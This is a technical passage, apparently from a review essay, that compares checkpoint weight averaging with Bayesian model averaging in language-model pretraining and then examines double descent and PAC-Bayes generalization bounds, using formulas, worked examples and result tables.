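Averaging has a cost as well. Older checkpoints lag behind, so including them undoes some of the recent progress. Suppose that the latest checkpoint is on average at the minimum, that each earlier one is a further distance d behind it, and that every checkpoint has independent noise with variance s². The mean of K checkpoints then has an expected squared distance from the minimum of

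((K−1)d/2)² + s²/K

The first term is lag and the second is noise. With d = 0.1, the totals are:

| Checkpoints averaged | s² = 1 | s² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.903 |

Averaging six checkpoints is best when there is a lot of noise. With little noise, averaging two helps slightly, but averaging three or more is worse than using the latest checkpoint alone. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) treats the usual methods as compromises between lag and noise. The plain mean is at one end and the latest checkpoint at the other. Exponential averages are close to the best compromises in between.

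Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, measured the compromise directly. They trained small 12-layer language models and mixed the latest checkpoint with the mean of recent ones:

ŵ = (1−α)·w_latest + α·w̄

When the learning rate ended at 5 per cent of its peak, the best mixture they tried, α = 0.4, lowered the validation loss by 0.0008 bits per byte of text, while the full average, α = 1, raised it by 0.0007. Ending the rate at 15 per cent instead made the latest checkpoint worse by 0.0038 bits per byte but improved the mixture. The rival explanation predicts this pattern, since a higher rate brings both more progress and more noise, and averaging removes some of the noise. In their simplest theoretical case, averaging two checkpoints doubles the best final step size.

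Lag can ruin an average when the checkpoints are far apart in training. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) reports that merging checkpoints of the language model Baichuan2 from 1,980 and 2,200 billion tokens gave 56.65 per cent on a Chinese exam benchmark, compared with 54.98 per cent for the later checkpoint alone. Merging the checkpoints from 220 and 2,200 billion tokens gave 25.26 per cent, barely better than the early checkpoint's 23.89.

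### Averages compared with decayed runs

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. If averaging substitutes for this decay, it should help most during the constant phase and make the model perform about as well as one trained through the decay phase.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, found large gains from averaging checkpoints while the learning rate was constant. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. On HumanEval, a programming test, averaging raised the score of a model with 13 billion weights from 31.1 to 36.6, and that of a model with 100 billion from 54.3 to 61.6. They then split the smaller model's training at 1.4 trillion tokens into two runs of 250 billion more tokens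 each, one with a constant learning rate and one with a decaying rate. The average of the constant-rate checkpoints was well ahead of the decaying run at first, when that run's rate was still high, but the two were about level later.

The averaging weights that worked best also fit the noise-cancelling explanation. At 204 billion tokens, when the model's parameters were still changing quickly, Li and colleagues got the best results by giving recent checkpoints more weight, and averaging over long stretches of training did worse than not averaging. Later in training, the choice of averaging weights hardly mattered. If the checkpoints had been posterior samples from the start, equal weights would have been right throughout.

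Tian and colleagues got results more favourable to averaging. They started from a checkpoint of Ling-mini, a 16.3-billion-weight model already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data. A plain mean of recent checkpoints scored 63.95 over a large set of benchmarks, compared with 62.67 for the best checkpoint from a run with learning-rate decay. The lead was about the same after fine-tuning.

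If averaging only substituted for decay, it should not outperform decay by 1.3 points, so this result may have another explanation. Bayesian averaging is unlikely to be that explanation, because the averaged model had a slightly higher language-modelling loss than the decayed one (0.697 against 0.675). That loss is a negative log likelihood, which BMA should improve first of all. The constant-rate run may have learned more from the new data because it kept taking large steps. When Tian and colleagues instead compared the two methods on the ordinary training data, at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, averages closely matched full decay runs.

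The faster training that Ajroldi and colleagues found also fits the noise-cancelling explanation. They left the learning-rate schedule unchanged, and averaging checkpoints gives much of the benefit of a lower learning rate before the schedule reaches that rate.

Li and colleagues explain the gain with a quadratic approximation to the loss. If A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the mean loss of k checkpoints exceeds the loss of their average by

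(1/2k) Σ (w_i − w̄)ᵀA(w_i − w̄)

One argument is that averaging works when the checkpoints deviate from the minimum in complementary directions. But if the loss curves upward in every direction, averaging any checkpoints that are not identical gives a lower loss than the mean of their individual losses, though not necessarily a lower loss than the latest or best checkpoint.

The formula also shows that cancelling noise helps in steep directions, where the spread of the checkpoints raises the loss. Bayesian averaging instead helps mainly in flat directions, where different weights fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for new inputs.

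### Why a single pass is far from a stationary distribution

Language models are typically trained on most of their data only once or a few times. The theory that treats SGD as a posterior sampler assumes a fixed dataset and a run long enough that the starting weights no longer matter. When every batch is new, the posterior keeps narrowing as data arrive, but the spread of the weights at a constant learning rate does not. Mandt and colleagues proposed averaging the weights over a full pass through the data to get a posterior sample, but even this would give only one sample per pass. The six checkpoints that SK Telecom merged into A.X K2 span about 8 billion of its 8.2 trillion pre-training tokens, or about a thousandth of a pass.

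Developers also change the data during the run. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports that German makes up 7.2 per cent of the data mixture for the model Soofi S in the constant phase and 15.3 per cent in the decay phase. Changing the mixture changes the loss function, so checkpoints from before and after the switch do not fluctuate around the same minimum.

Late checkpoints also show signs of steady movement. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models with 124 million to 2 billion weights. The loss halfway between two neighbouring checkpoints was lower than at either checkpoint, which suggests the run was bouncing between the walls of a valley. They then took a moving average of the checkpoints, eight at a time. Going from one average to the next, the loss fell steadily. Over 94 per cent of the variance among five successive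 averages lay along a single line.

A random walk smoothed in the same way would also produce such a line. With five points in a space with millions of dimensions, about 96 per cent of its variance would lie along one line, because neighbouring windows share seven of their eight checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues are wrong to argue that it would still spread equally in all directions. Independent draws around a fixed centre would have about 65 per cent of their variance along one line. The measured figure is therefore evidence against independent posterior samples, but it doesn't show that the weights were moving in a consistent direction.

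The falling loss is better evidence that the weights had not reached a stationary distribution. Zhou and colleagues also moved the weights beyond the latest average, along the same line, and reached a lower loss without any further training. At a stationary distribution, successive averages would fluctuate around the centre, and no direction would consistently lower the loss.

This is strong evidence against the strong version of the Bayesian explanation in language-model pre-training. The weak version only requires the averaged predictions to be close to those of Bayesian model averaging, so it can be true without a stationary distribution.

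### Predictions on which the explanations differ

| Comparison | If averaging approximates BMA | If averaging cancels noise | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate average against a decayed model | The average wins, because the decayed model is a single hypothesis | About equal | About equal on ordinary data, with a 1.3-point lead for averaging on new data |
| Averaging after the rate has decayed | Still helps if the checkpoints disagree | Little or no gain | Small or mixed gains |
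| Averaged predictions against averaged weights | Predictions do at least as well | Weights can do better | Weights usually beat majority votes |
| Confidence on unfamiliar inputs | Lower than a decayed model's | Similar to a decayed model's | None of these studies reports it |

Production models provide most of the evidence on averaging after decay. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained on 25 trillion tokens, with the learning rate falling over the last 5 trillion. Averaged checkpoints outperformed single ones while the learning rate was constant, but the lead shrank during the decay and had largely vanished by the end. The developers still chose an average, taken over 500 billion tokens, as their final base model.

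The Soofi S developers tried 22 merges of checkpoints from late in training, when the learning rate was low. The merge with the best overall ranking raised accuracy on German tasks from 80.10 to 80.34 per cent but lowered it on English tasks from 77.39 to 77.28 per cent. They kept the unmerged checkpoint. The A.X K2 developers say their merged model beat every checkpoint used to make it, though they give no scores. They held the learning rate constant at a tenth of its peak during the last stage of pre-training, so there was probably still some noise to cancel.

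Tian and colleagues tested checkpoint averaging combined with learning-rate decay more systematically. Averaging checkpoints from a run with a decaying learning rate gave no improvement over decay alone, and neither did lowering the learning rate after averaging. They conclude that the two methods are alternative ways to get a similar result.

However, the vanishing gain is weaker evidence against the Bayesian explanation than it looks, because both explanations predict it. At a very low learning rate the checkpoints are nearly identical, so their average can't represent a posterior any better than a single checkpoint can. Comparing a constant-rate average with a decayed model is more informative, because the constant-rate checkpoints still differ. Noise cancellation explains the results of that comparison better, except for the average's lead on new data in Tian's results.

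Nishida and colleagues compared weight averaging with majority voting over the same checkpoints, using up to 20 checkpoints and models with 150 million to 13 billion weights. Weight averaging tended to raise the mean score more than voting did, especially with many checkpoints, even though voting required running every checkpoint. If the benefit came from combining different hypotheses, voting should have done at least as well.

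But a vote uses only each checkpoint's top answer, not its probabilities, so it is a crude version of BMA. A fairer test would average the probabilities and compare the negative log likelihood (NLL). On Maddox and colleagues' image networks, that test gave a mixed result.

Nishida and colleagues assume that the score changes linearly between nearby checkpoints, so the averaged weights score about as well as the checkpoints do on average. This explains why averaging made their scores steadier but not why it raised them. The increase must come from curvature, as in Li's formula.

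A benefit from averaging several runs might support the Bayesian explanation, since different runs can find different solutions. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) started several training branches from one pre-trained language model, varying the data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimiser. They averaged the best checkpoints within each branch, then averaged the results across branches. With the same total number of training tokens, the combined model beat the best average from a single run, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning.

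Their analysis treats this as cancelling a second kind of noise. Averaging K checkpoints in each of N branches gives an expected excess loss of roughly

B + V_within/(NK) + V_between/N

where B is the loss from errors that all the branches share, V_within comes from fluctuations during a branch, and V_between comes from errors that persist throughout it. (K is smaller than the actual number of checkpoints if their fluctuations are correlated.) With only one branch, N = 1, more checkpoints reduce V_within but leave V_between untouched.

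The formula assumes that all branches lie around a single minimum, so it treats their differences as errors. BMA would treat the branches as different hypotheses and keep their disagreement in the predictions. Averaging the weights removes that disagreement, because the result is a single network. Comparing this network with the averaged predictions of the branches, particularly on unfamiliar text, would help show which view is right.

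The most direct test is whether a model becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs, because cancelling noise gives it no reason to be less confident where it lacks data. The language-model studies report benchmark scores, losses and stability instead. In image classification, SWAG beat even temperature-scaled SWA on photographs from a different source, which gives some support to the Bayesian explanation. Both methods use the same averaged weights, so SWAG's advantage must come from the spread around them, which weight averaging discards. A similar test for language models would compare the averaged probabilities of checkpoints from a constant-rate run with those of a decayed model, on both familiar and unfamiliar text. Temperature scaling would have to come first, so that a general difference in confidence isn't mistaken for a response to unfamiliar text.

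## Does Bayesian averaging remove double descent?

As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Statisticians had expected a single U-shaped curve, because a small model misses real structure in the data and a large one also fits the noise. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit every training example. Manfred Opper and colleagues found an early case in 1990, and Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made the pattern widely known in 2019.

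Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then found double descent in deep networks when they varied model size, training time or the amount of data. They define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the size of the largest training set it can fit almost perfectly. The peak in test error appears when the effective complexity is close to the actual number of training examples. Wider networks and longer training raise the effective complexity, so either can take a model up to the peak and past it. Adding data can move a network that was well past the peak back onto it, which makes its test error worse. Mislabelled examples make the peak much higher, and many experiments add some deliberately.

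These networks were all trained by optimisation, which finds a single setting of the weights. Near the threshold, few settings fit the data, so training ends at one of them even if it generalises badly. Does the peak remain if we average over the posterior instead?

### Wider networks with MultiSWAG

Wilson and Izmailov predicted that double descent would not occur under Bayesian model averaging. They argued that standard priors over weights make sensible functions more probable than strange ones, so a more flexible model should not generalise worse as long as we average over its posterior.

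The experiments used ResNet-18 at many widths on CIFAR-100, with either the original training labels or 10 or 20 per cent of them randomly reshuffled. Single networks trained with SGD had a peak in test error, especially with reshuffled labels. SWAG, which draws networks from around one solution, lowered the peak, but it was still clear with 20 per cent of the labels reshuffled. With MultiSWAG, which does the same around several independent solutions, both test error and negative log likelihood (NLL) fell steadily as the network got wider.

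But MultiSWAG averaged 100 networks, or 200 in the 20 per cent case, while each SGD result came from one network. Wilson and Izmailov do not report an ordinary deep ensemble of the same size, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of Bayesian averaging from that of averaging in general. It does suggest that independent runs matter, because SWAG still showed a peak after averaging 20 networks from one run, and the peak shrank as Wilson and Izmailov added runs to MultiSWAG.

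### Linear regression near the threshold

In linear regression we can calculate the exact Bayesian answer. Suppose there are n training examples and p = γn parameters. Each input is a list of p independent standard normal numbers, and each label is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance 0.25. The squares of the true weights sum to 1. The excess error is the mean squared difference between a model's prediction and the noise-free label, so a model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1.

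Gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit, the shortest weight vector among those that fit the training data best. For large n its excess error is

0.25·γ/(1−γ) for γ < 1

(1 − 1/γ) + 0.25/(γ−1) for γ > 1

For the Bayesian answer, we give each weight a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/p, which matches the true size of the signal. The posterior mean is then the ridge regression solution, which minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖², with λ = 0.25γ. Its excess error is

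[0.75γ − 1 + √((1 − 0.75γ)² + γ²)] / (2γ)

The table also includes a single draw from the posterior and a posterior whose likelihood is tempered to T = 0.01.

| Parameters per example, γ | Minimum-norm fit | Posterior mean | One posterior draw | Posterior mean at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.62 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.39 | 0.78 | 2.40 |
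| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.75 |

The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs happen to vary very little. At γ = 0.9, their smallest variance in any direction is about 0.003, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. The minimum-norm fit needs very large weights along such directions to fit noise in the labels. The smallest variance reaches zero at γ = 1. At γ = 2, the smallest nonzero variance is 0.17, so the problem is less severe. Ridge regression in effect adds λ to each variance. At γ = 0.9, λ is 0.225, which is large enough to stop the low-variance directions from dominating.

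A single posterior draw has no peak either. The true weights and the draw are equally far from the posterior mean on average, so a draw has exactly twice the posterior mean's excess error at every γ. In this example the prior removes the peak, and averaging then halves the excess error. A single model with the right weight decay would do just as well as the average, because the mean of a Gaussian posterior is also its most probable point. Nakkiran and colleagues, cited by Wilson and Izmailov, found that tuned weight decay can mitigate double descent.

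With p fixed, the table also shows the effect of adding data. Going from γ = 2 to γ = 0.9 means training on 2.2 times as many examples, yet the error of the minimum-norm fit triples, while the posterior mean improves throughout. Extra data cannot raise the expected error of any Bayesian model with the right prior and likelihood, because no other method does better on average, including one that ignores the extra data. This guarantee doesn't extend to model size, since each size has its own prior. Here the posterior mean gets worse as γ rises, because the same total signal is spread over more unknown weights, so there is no second descent.

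The last column shows that a Bayesian model can have the peak too. Tempering the likelihood to T = 0.01 is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of 0.0025, which is 100 times too small. The posterior mean then fits much of the noise, and its error peaks at about 2.4. A prior variance that is 100 times too large gives the same posterior mean and the same peak. As the assumed noise variance goes to zero, the posterior mean approaches the minimum-norm fit. Wenzel and colleagues found that cold posteriors predicted best on carefully labelled images, but this calculation suggests that such low temperatures could worsen predictions on the mislabelled data common in double-descent experiments.

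Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, argue that double descent has a natural Bayesian interpretation, in which the prior over a model's parameters causes the second descent. The linear example supports the claim that the prior matters. However, they computed their curve by fitting polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from a sine wave, using the minimum-norm fit at each degree instead of a posterior mean, so it doesn't show a Bayesian model with a peak. They also point out that a full Bayesian treatment would average over model sizes as well, which would leave no curve against model size to plot.

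### Averaging the trajectory can imitate a prior

A training run that never uses a prior can still produce the ridge solution, if we average its iterates in the right way. Write the quadratic loss as L(w) = ½wᵀAw − bᵀw. Gradient descent starts at w_0 = 0 and takes steps

w_(t+1) = w_t − η(Aw_t − b)

where η is the learning rate. Now average all the iterates with weights that shrink by a factor β at each step:

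w̄ = Σ (1−β)βᵗ w_t

Multiply the update for step t by (1−β)βᵗ and add up the updates for all steps. Because w_0 is zero, the left side adds up to w̄/β, which gives

w̄/β = w̄ − η(Aw̄ − b)

Rearranging,

(A + ((1−β)/(βη))·I) w̄ = b

This is exactly ridge regression with penalty λ = (1−β)/(βη). *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent* (Neu and Rosasco, 2018) proves that the corresponding result for SGD holds on average over the random batches. *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging* (2020) extends the idea to other optimisers and to strongly convex and smooth losses.

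Unlike an exponential moving average, this average gives the most weight to the earliest iterates. In the linear example at γ = 1, the right penalty is 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, this requires β = 0.976, so the first 28 iterates get half the total weight. At that stage gradient descent has learned the strong directions but has hardly moved along the weak ones, where it would fit mostly noise.

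Averaging late checkpoints does not remove the peak. Past the threshold, the iterates converge to the minimum-norm fit, so averaging them changes nothing. Below the threshold, SGD at a constant rate fluctuates around the least-squares solution, and a long average such as SWA approaches that solution, which has an excess error of 2.25 at γ = 0.9. Averaging cancels the noise from the random batches but not the noise in the labels, which is the same for every checkpoint.

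Neu and Rosasco point out that geometric averaging lets someone who stores the iterates of one run try many penalties without retraining, by averaging those iterates with different values of β. However, a strong penalty puts most of the weight on a few early iterates, so little of their batch noise cancels.

The geometric average supports the weak version of the Bayesian explanation, which requires only that its predictions match those of Bayesian averaging. It reproduces the posterior mean, even though the iterates lie along a path from zero to the minimum-norm fit and do not resemble posterior samples.

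### Can variance reduction explain the result?

In the linear example, every run of gradient descent from zero reaches the same weights, so an ensemble of separate runs would still have the peak. Neural networks differ from run to run, and averaging them can remove the peak even without a prior.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, study a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the output weights. This is a simple model of networks in the "lazy" regime, where training barely changes the weights. They divide its test error into a bias and three variances, which come from noise in the labels, the random starting weights and the choice of training inputs.

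With almost no weight decay, the variances from label noise and starting weights go to infinity when the number of hidden units equals the number of training examples. The bias and the variance from the choice of inputs stay finite, and they are constant once there are more hidden units than training examples. The second descent therefore comes entirely from the fall in the variances from label noise and starting weights.

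d'Ascoli and colleagues then average the predictions of K networks that have different starting weights but the same training data. The parts of the variances that diverge shrink in proportion to 1/K. With infinitely many networks the peak disappears, and the error stays constant beyond the threshold. In their comparison, this ensemble also beat a single network with the best possible weight decay. It gave every network equal weight and used no posterior probabilities.

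All checkpoints from one run share their starting weights. In this model they also share their hidden features, so averaging them cannot reduce the variance due to the starting weights. Real networks change their features during training, but the same limitation may explain why SWAG only lowered the peak while MultiSWAG removed it.

Assigning the variance to particular causes can be misleading. Suppose a prediction is the product of two independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, one for the starting weights and one for the data. Its variance is 1, and all of it comes from the interaction between the starting weights and the data. But if we average over the starting weights first, the prediction is always zero, so the whole variance seems to come from the starting weights, and it seems to come from the data if we average over the data first.

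*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) avoids this ambiguity by giving each interaction its own term. It finds that, for a similar random-features model, only two terms diverge at the threshold. One is the interaction between starting weights and training inputs, and the other also involves label noise. Label noise therefore makes the peak worse, but the peak exists even without it.

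The diverging terms are interactions between the starting weights and the data sample, so averaging over either one removes the peak. We can average networks trained from different starting weights, or we can use bagging, which trains each network on a different sample of the data. Bagging is not Bayesian model averaging, because a posterior uses the one dataset that was observed. Since bagging also removes the peak, the absence of a peak is weak evidence that a method approximates Bayesian model averaging.

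The Bayesian and variance-reduction explanations overlap in one case. In the model of d'Ascoli and colleagues, an infinite ensemble past the threshold approaches the predictions of a single infinitely wide network. Those predictions are the posterior mean of a Gaussian process whose assumed noise level is set by the weight decay. Cancelling the variance from starting weights therefore leads to a Bayesian answer, though one that assumes almost noise-free labels.

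d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained five-layer networks on a simplified version of CIFAR-10. When the weights stayed close to their starting values, an ensemble of 20 had a roughly constant error beyond the threshold. When the weights moved further, the ensemble did best near the threshold and got worse as the networks grew. Averaging removed the peak and the second descent together, which differs from the steady improvement that Wilson and Izmailov found with larger networks on a harder task.

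### Sampling the posterior at every width

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) provides the closest test of the original question. Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, after randomising 20 or 100 per cent of the training labels. At each width they compared eight SGD runs with eight chains of SGLD, a sampler that adds noise to its gradients. The sampler targeted the ordinary posterior (T = 1) under a Gaussian prior. They kept ten networks from each chain and averaged the predictions of all 80.

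The SGD networks had a marked peak in test NLL near the threshold at both noise levels, while the SGLD average had no pronounced peak at either. The difference was largest with fully random labels, where the network with 14 channels in its first layer had a mean NLL of 8.66 with SGD and 2.303 with the SGLD average. The best possible NLL on such labels is log 10, or about 2.303, which a predictor gets by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1.

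A rough calculation shows why the posterior can favour weights that do not fit random labels. Compared with uniform guessing, a perfect fit to all 50,000 labels raises the log likelihood by 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000. This network has about 76,000 weights, so the gain is about 1.5 per weight. If a perfect fit confines the weights, on average, to less than about 22 per cent of their prior range, the loss of volume outweighs the gain in fit. PAC-Bayes bounds measure a similar trade-off with a KL divergence. SGD without weight decay does not account for volume, so it fits the labels whenever it can.

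Since their average scored 2.303, the sampled networks must have been close to uniform themselves. If each of the 80 had put all its probability on one class, chosen independently at random, their average would have scored about 2.37, because some classes would have received too few votes by chance. As in the linear example, averaging was therefore not the main reason the peak disappeared, at least with fully random labels.

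Cheng and Spiegel did not separate the effect of the prior from the effect of averaging. Their SGD runs had no weight decay, while the sampler had both a prior and added noise. A single SGD network with matching weight decay would be a useful comparison, as would the score of a single sampled network at 20 per cent noise.

They also averaged ordinary SGD networks from an earlier set of runs with batch normalisation. With 20 per cent noise, averaging 32 networks removed the peak in classification error, whereas the SGLD average only reduced it. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in NLL but did not remove it. Overconfidence can explain why the peak remained. If 16 networks are each certain of a class chosen independently at random from ten, all of them miss the correct class in 0.9^16, or 19 per cent, of cases, and each of these cases has an enormous NLL. Classification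 error does not reveal this problem because it does not measure confidence.

The chains may not have converged to the posterior, and Cheng and Spiegel say that their checks do not establish that they did. In runs twice as long, with either the original step size or half of it, the average's NLL changed by at most 0.019. But at 20 per cent noise the predictions shifted by 0.065 to 0.117 in total variation. The larger shift is about the size of the gap between a deep ensemble and HMC in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison. The absence of a peak therefore seems more reliable than the exact predictions.

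The paper derives an upper bound, with four terms, on the excess test loss of the best-fitting model. One term is the loss that any predictor must incur, in the worst case, from not knowing the right parameters. It can only grow as the class of models grows, so it cannot produce a second descent. Another is the extra loss from using the best-fitting model instead of a Bayesian average. In a small histogram model, where the terms can be calculated exactly, the loss from not knowing the parameters kept rising once there were enough bins to represent the truth, while the extra loss from the best-fitting model peaked. The paper does not measure either term for deep networks, where the bound may be loose.

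Cheng and Spiegel also repeated one of Belkin's original experiments, which used random forests. The model first grows by adding leaves to a single decision tree until the tree fits the training data, and then by adding more trees and averaging them. The second descent is therefore an effect of averaging by construction. A Bayesian-style ensemble of regression trees had a much lower loss near the threshold than the forest.

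### Double descent during training

Bayesian model averaging has no training-time peak to remove, because the exact posterior, unlike an average of checkpoints, does not depend on training time. Wilson and Izmailov varied the width of their networks and kept the training schedule fixed, as did Cheng and Spiegel, so their results do not show what averaging does to a training-time peak.

A small linear example shows what could happen. Suppose a model has 100 features that it learns quickly and one that it learns 100 times more slowly. The fast features together carry a signal of 1, and so does the slow feature. Fitting any feature completely also adds 0.01 of error from noise in the labels. If f is the fraction of the fast weights learned so far and s is the fraction of the slow weight, the excess error is

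(1−f)² + f² + (1−s)² + 0.01s²

Let f = 1 − e^(−t) and s = 1 − e^(−t/100) be the fractions of the fast and slow features that the model has learned by training time t. The error starts at 2 and falls to 1.49 at t = 0.7, as the model learns the signal in the fast features. It then rises to 1.89 at t = 4.6, as the model fits their noise, and finally falls to 1.01 as the model learns the slow feature. Stopping at the first minimum avoids the peak but leaves the error at 1.49 instead of 1.01.

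| Predictor | Excess error |
|---|---|
| First minimum, t = 0.7 | 1.49 |
| Peak, t = 4.6 | 1.89 |
| Final weights, or an average of late checkpoints | 1.01 |
| Best possible average over the whole run | 0.67 |
| Posterior mean | 0.51 |

The best average combines two thirds of the final weights with one third of the starting point, where all the weights are zero. This shrinks every weight by a third, which removes some of the noise but also some of the signal. With a prior that has the right scale for each group of features, the posterior mean halves the fast weights and keeps 99 per cent of the slow one. No average of checkpoints can do this, because every checkpoint has learned at least as much of the fast features as of the slow one.

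## What do PAC-Bayes bounds say about averaged models?

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use the trade-off between fit and volume that kept the posterior from fitting random labels in the last section to guarantee a limit on test error. They apply to a distribution over models, such as a posterior or a SWAG Gaussian. The guarantee covers a model drawn at random from that distribution, and an average of many models can do much better, so the bounds may only partly explain why averaged models generalise.

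### The bound and its terms

Let P be a prior over models, fixed before anyone looks at the training data, and let Q be any other distribution over the same models. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, a standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples:

average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from the prior, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The number δ is the chance that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The bound holds for every Q at once, so Q can depend on the training data in any way. The training examples must be independent draws from the same source as the test examples.

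The reason for the KL term is easiest to see with a countable list of models. For one model fixed in advance, the probability that its training error falls more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). With many models, some will have a low training error by luck. The proof in Wilson (2025), *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, deals with this by dividing the permitted failure probability among the models, so that model h gets the share P(h)δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share gives

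t = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies its own bound, including whichever one training selects.

This argument works only if the shares are fixed before we see the data. Otherwise we could train a network, set P equal to Q and get a KL of zero. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound would then add 1 percentage point to the training error. For a network that had memorised random two-class labels, it would wrongly cap the test error at 1 per cent, when the true error is 50 per cent.

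Spreading Q over many good models makes the bound tighter. Suppose P gives equal probability to a million models, and a thousand of them fit the data equally well. The bound's KL term is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, if Q always picks the same one of the thousand, but only ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, if Q picks among them uniformly at random. A broad region of good solutions therefore gets a better guarantee than an isolated solution.

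With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 2 per cent, the bound gives:

| KL divergence (nats) | Bound on average test error (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 9.1 |
| 5,000 | 24.4 |
| 50,000 | 72.7 |
| 96,000 | 100 |

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees only what we already know, such as that the error cannot exceed 100 per cent.

### Why a SWAG Gaussian gives no useful bound

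For Gaussians with independent weights, each weight adds

½(r − 1 − ln r) + m²/(2σ²)

to the KL, where r is the variance under Q divided by the variance under P, m is the distance between the two means, and σ is the prior's standard deviation. If Q has a tenth of the prior's spread, then r = 0.01 and the weight adds 1.81 nats even if the mean has not moved. Ten million such weights add 18 million nats, and the bound on test error is about 1,350 per cent. To bring the total down to 5,000 nats, each weight would need to keep about 98 per cent of the prior's spread. The correlations that SWAG records don't help, because with an independent prior they only increase the KL for given variances.

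A plain set of checkpoints is worse still. It puts all its probability on a few points, so its KL from a continuous prior is infinite. If the weights have finite precision, the prior can give each setting some probability, and J distinct, equally weighted checkpoints then have

KL = (1/J) Σ ln(1/P(w_j)) − ln J

Using ten checkpoints instead of one therefore saves only ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

The exact posterior can have a much smaller KL because it keeps the prior's full width in directions where the data don't constrain the weights, so those directions add nothing to the KL. Suppose the data narrow 1,000 directions to a tenth of the prior's spread without moving the means, and leave the rest of the ten million unchanged. The KL is then about 1,800 nats and the bound is 15.5 per cent. A Gaussian fitted to SGD checkpoints is far too narrow in the unconstrained directions. This narrowness helped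 SWAG on corrupted images but makes the bound useless.

### How researchers obtained useful bounds

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, deliberately widened the Gaussian. They trained networks with SGD on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then placed a Gaussian around the solution, with a separate variance for each weight, and adjusted its centre and variances by gradient descent on the bound itself. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which don't depend on the data, so that only the distance the weights moved during training counted towards the bound. They chose the prior's width afterwards from a fixed list, which requires a small extra term in the bound.

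| Network and labels | Weights | KL (nats) | Test error of random draws (%) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3 | 135.2 |

The first network has a KL of only 0.011 nats per weight. Its bound is below the 24 per cent that the square-root formula gives, because Dziugaite and Roy used a version that is tighter when the training error is low. The bounds are still about five times the actual error, but they distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorised random labels.

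For larger networks, compression worked better. If a code can describe a trained network in b bits, a prior that favours short descriptions gives that network a probability of roughly 2^(−b), so the KL is about 0.69b nats. With this approach, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained an upper bound of 96.5 per cent on the ImageNet error rate. Guessing at random among the 1,000 classes has an error rate of 99.9 per cent.

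Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They wrote the weights as θ = θ₀ + Aw, where θ₀ is the random starting weights and A is a fixed random matrix, and trained only the short vector w. For CIFAR-10, w had 3,500 entries, each with one of seven values, so the whole image classifier can be encoded in at most 3,500 × log₂7 ≈ 9,800 bits, or about 1.2 kilobytes.

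Their bounds depend heavily on the prior, as these percentages show:

| Dataset | Prior fixed in advance | Prior from another dataset | Prior from part of the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

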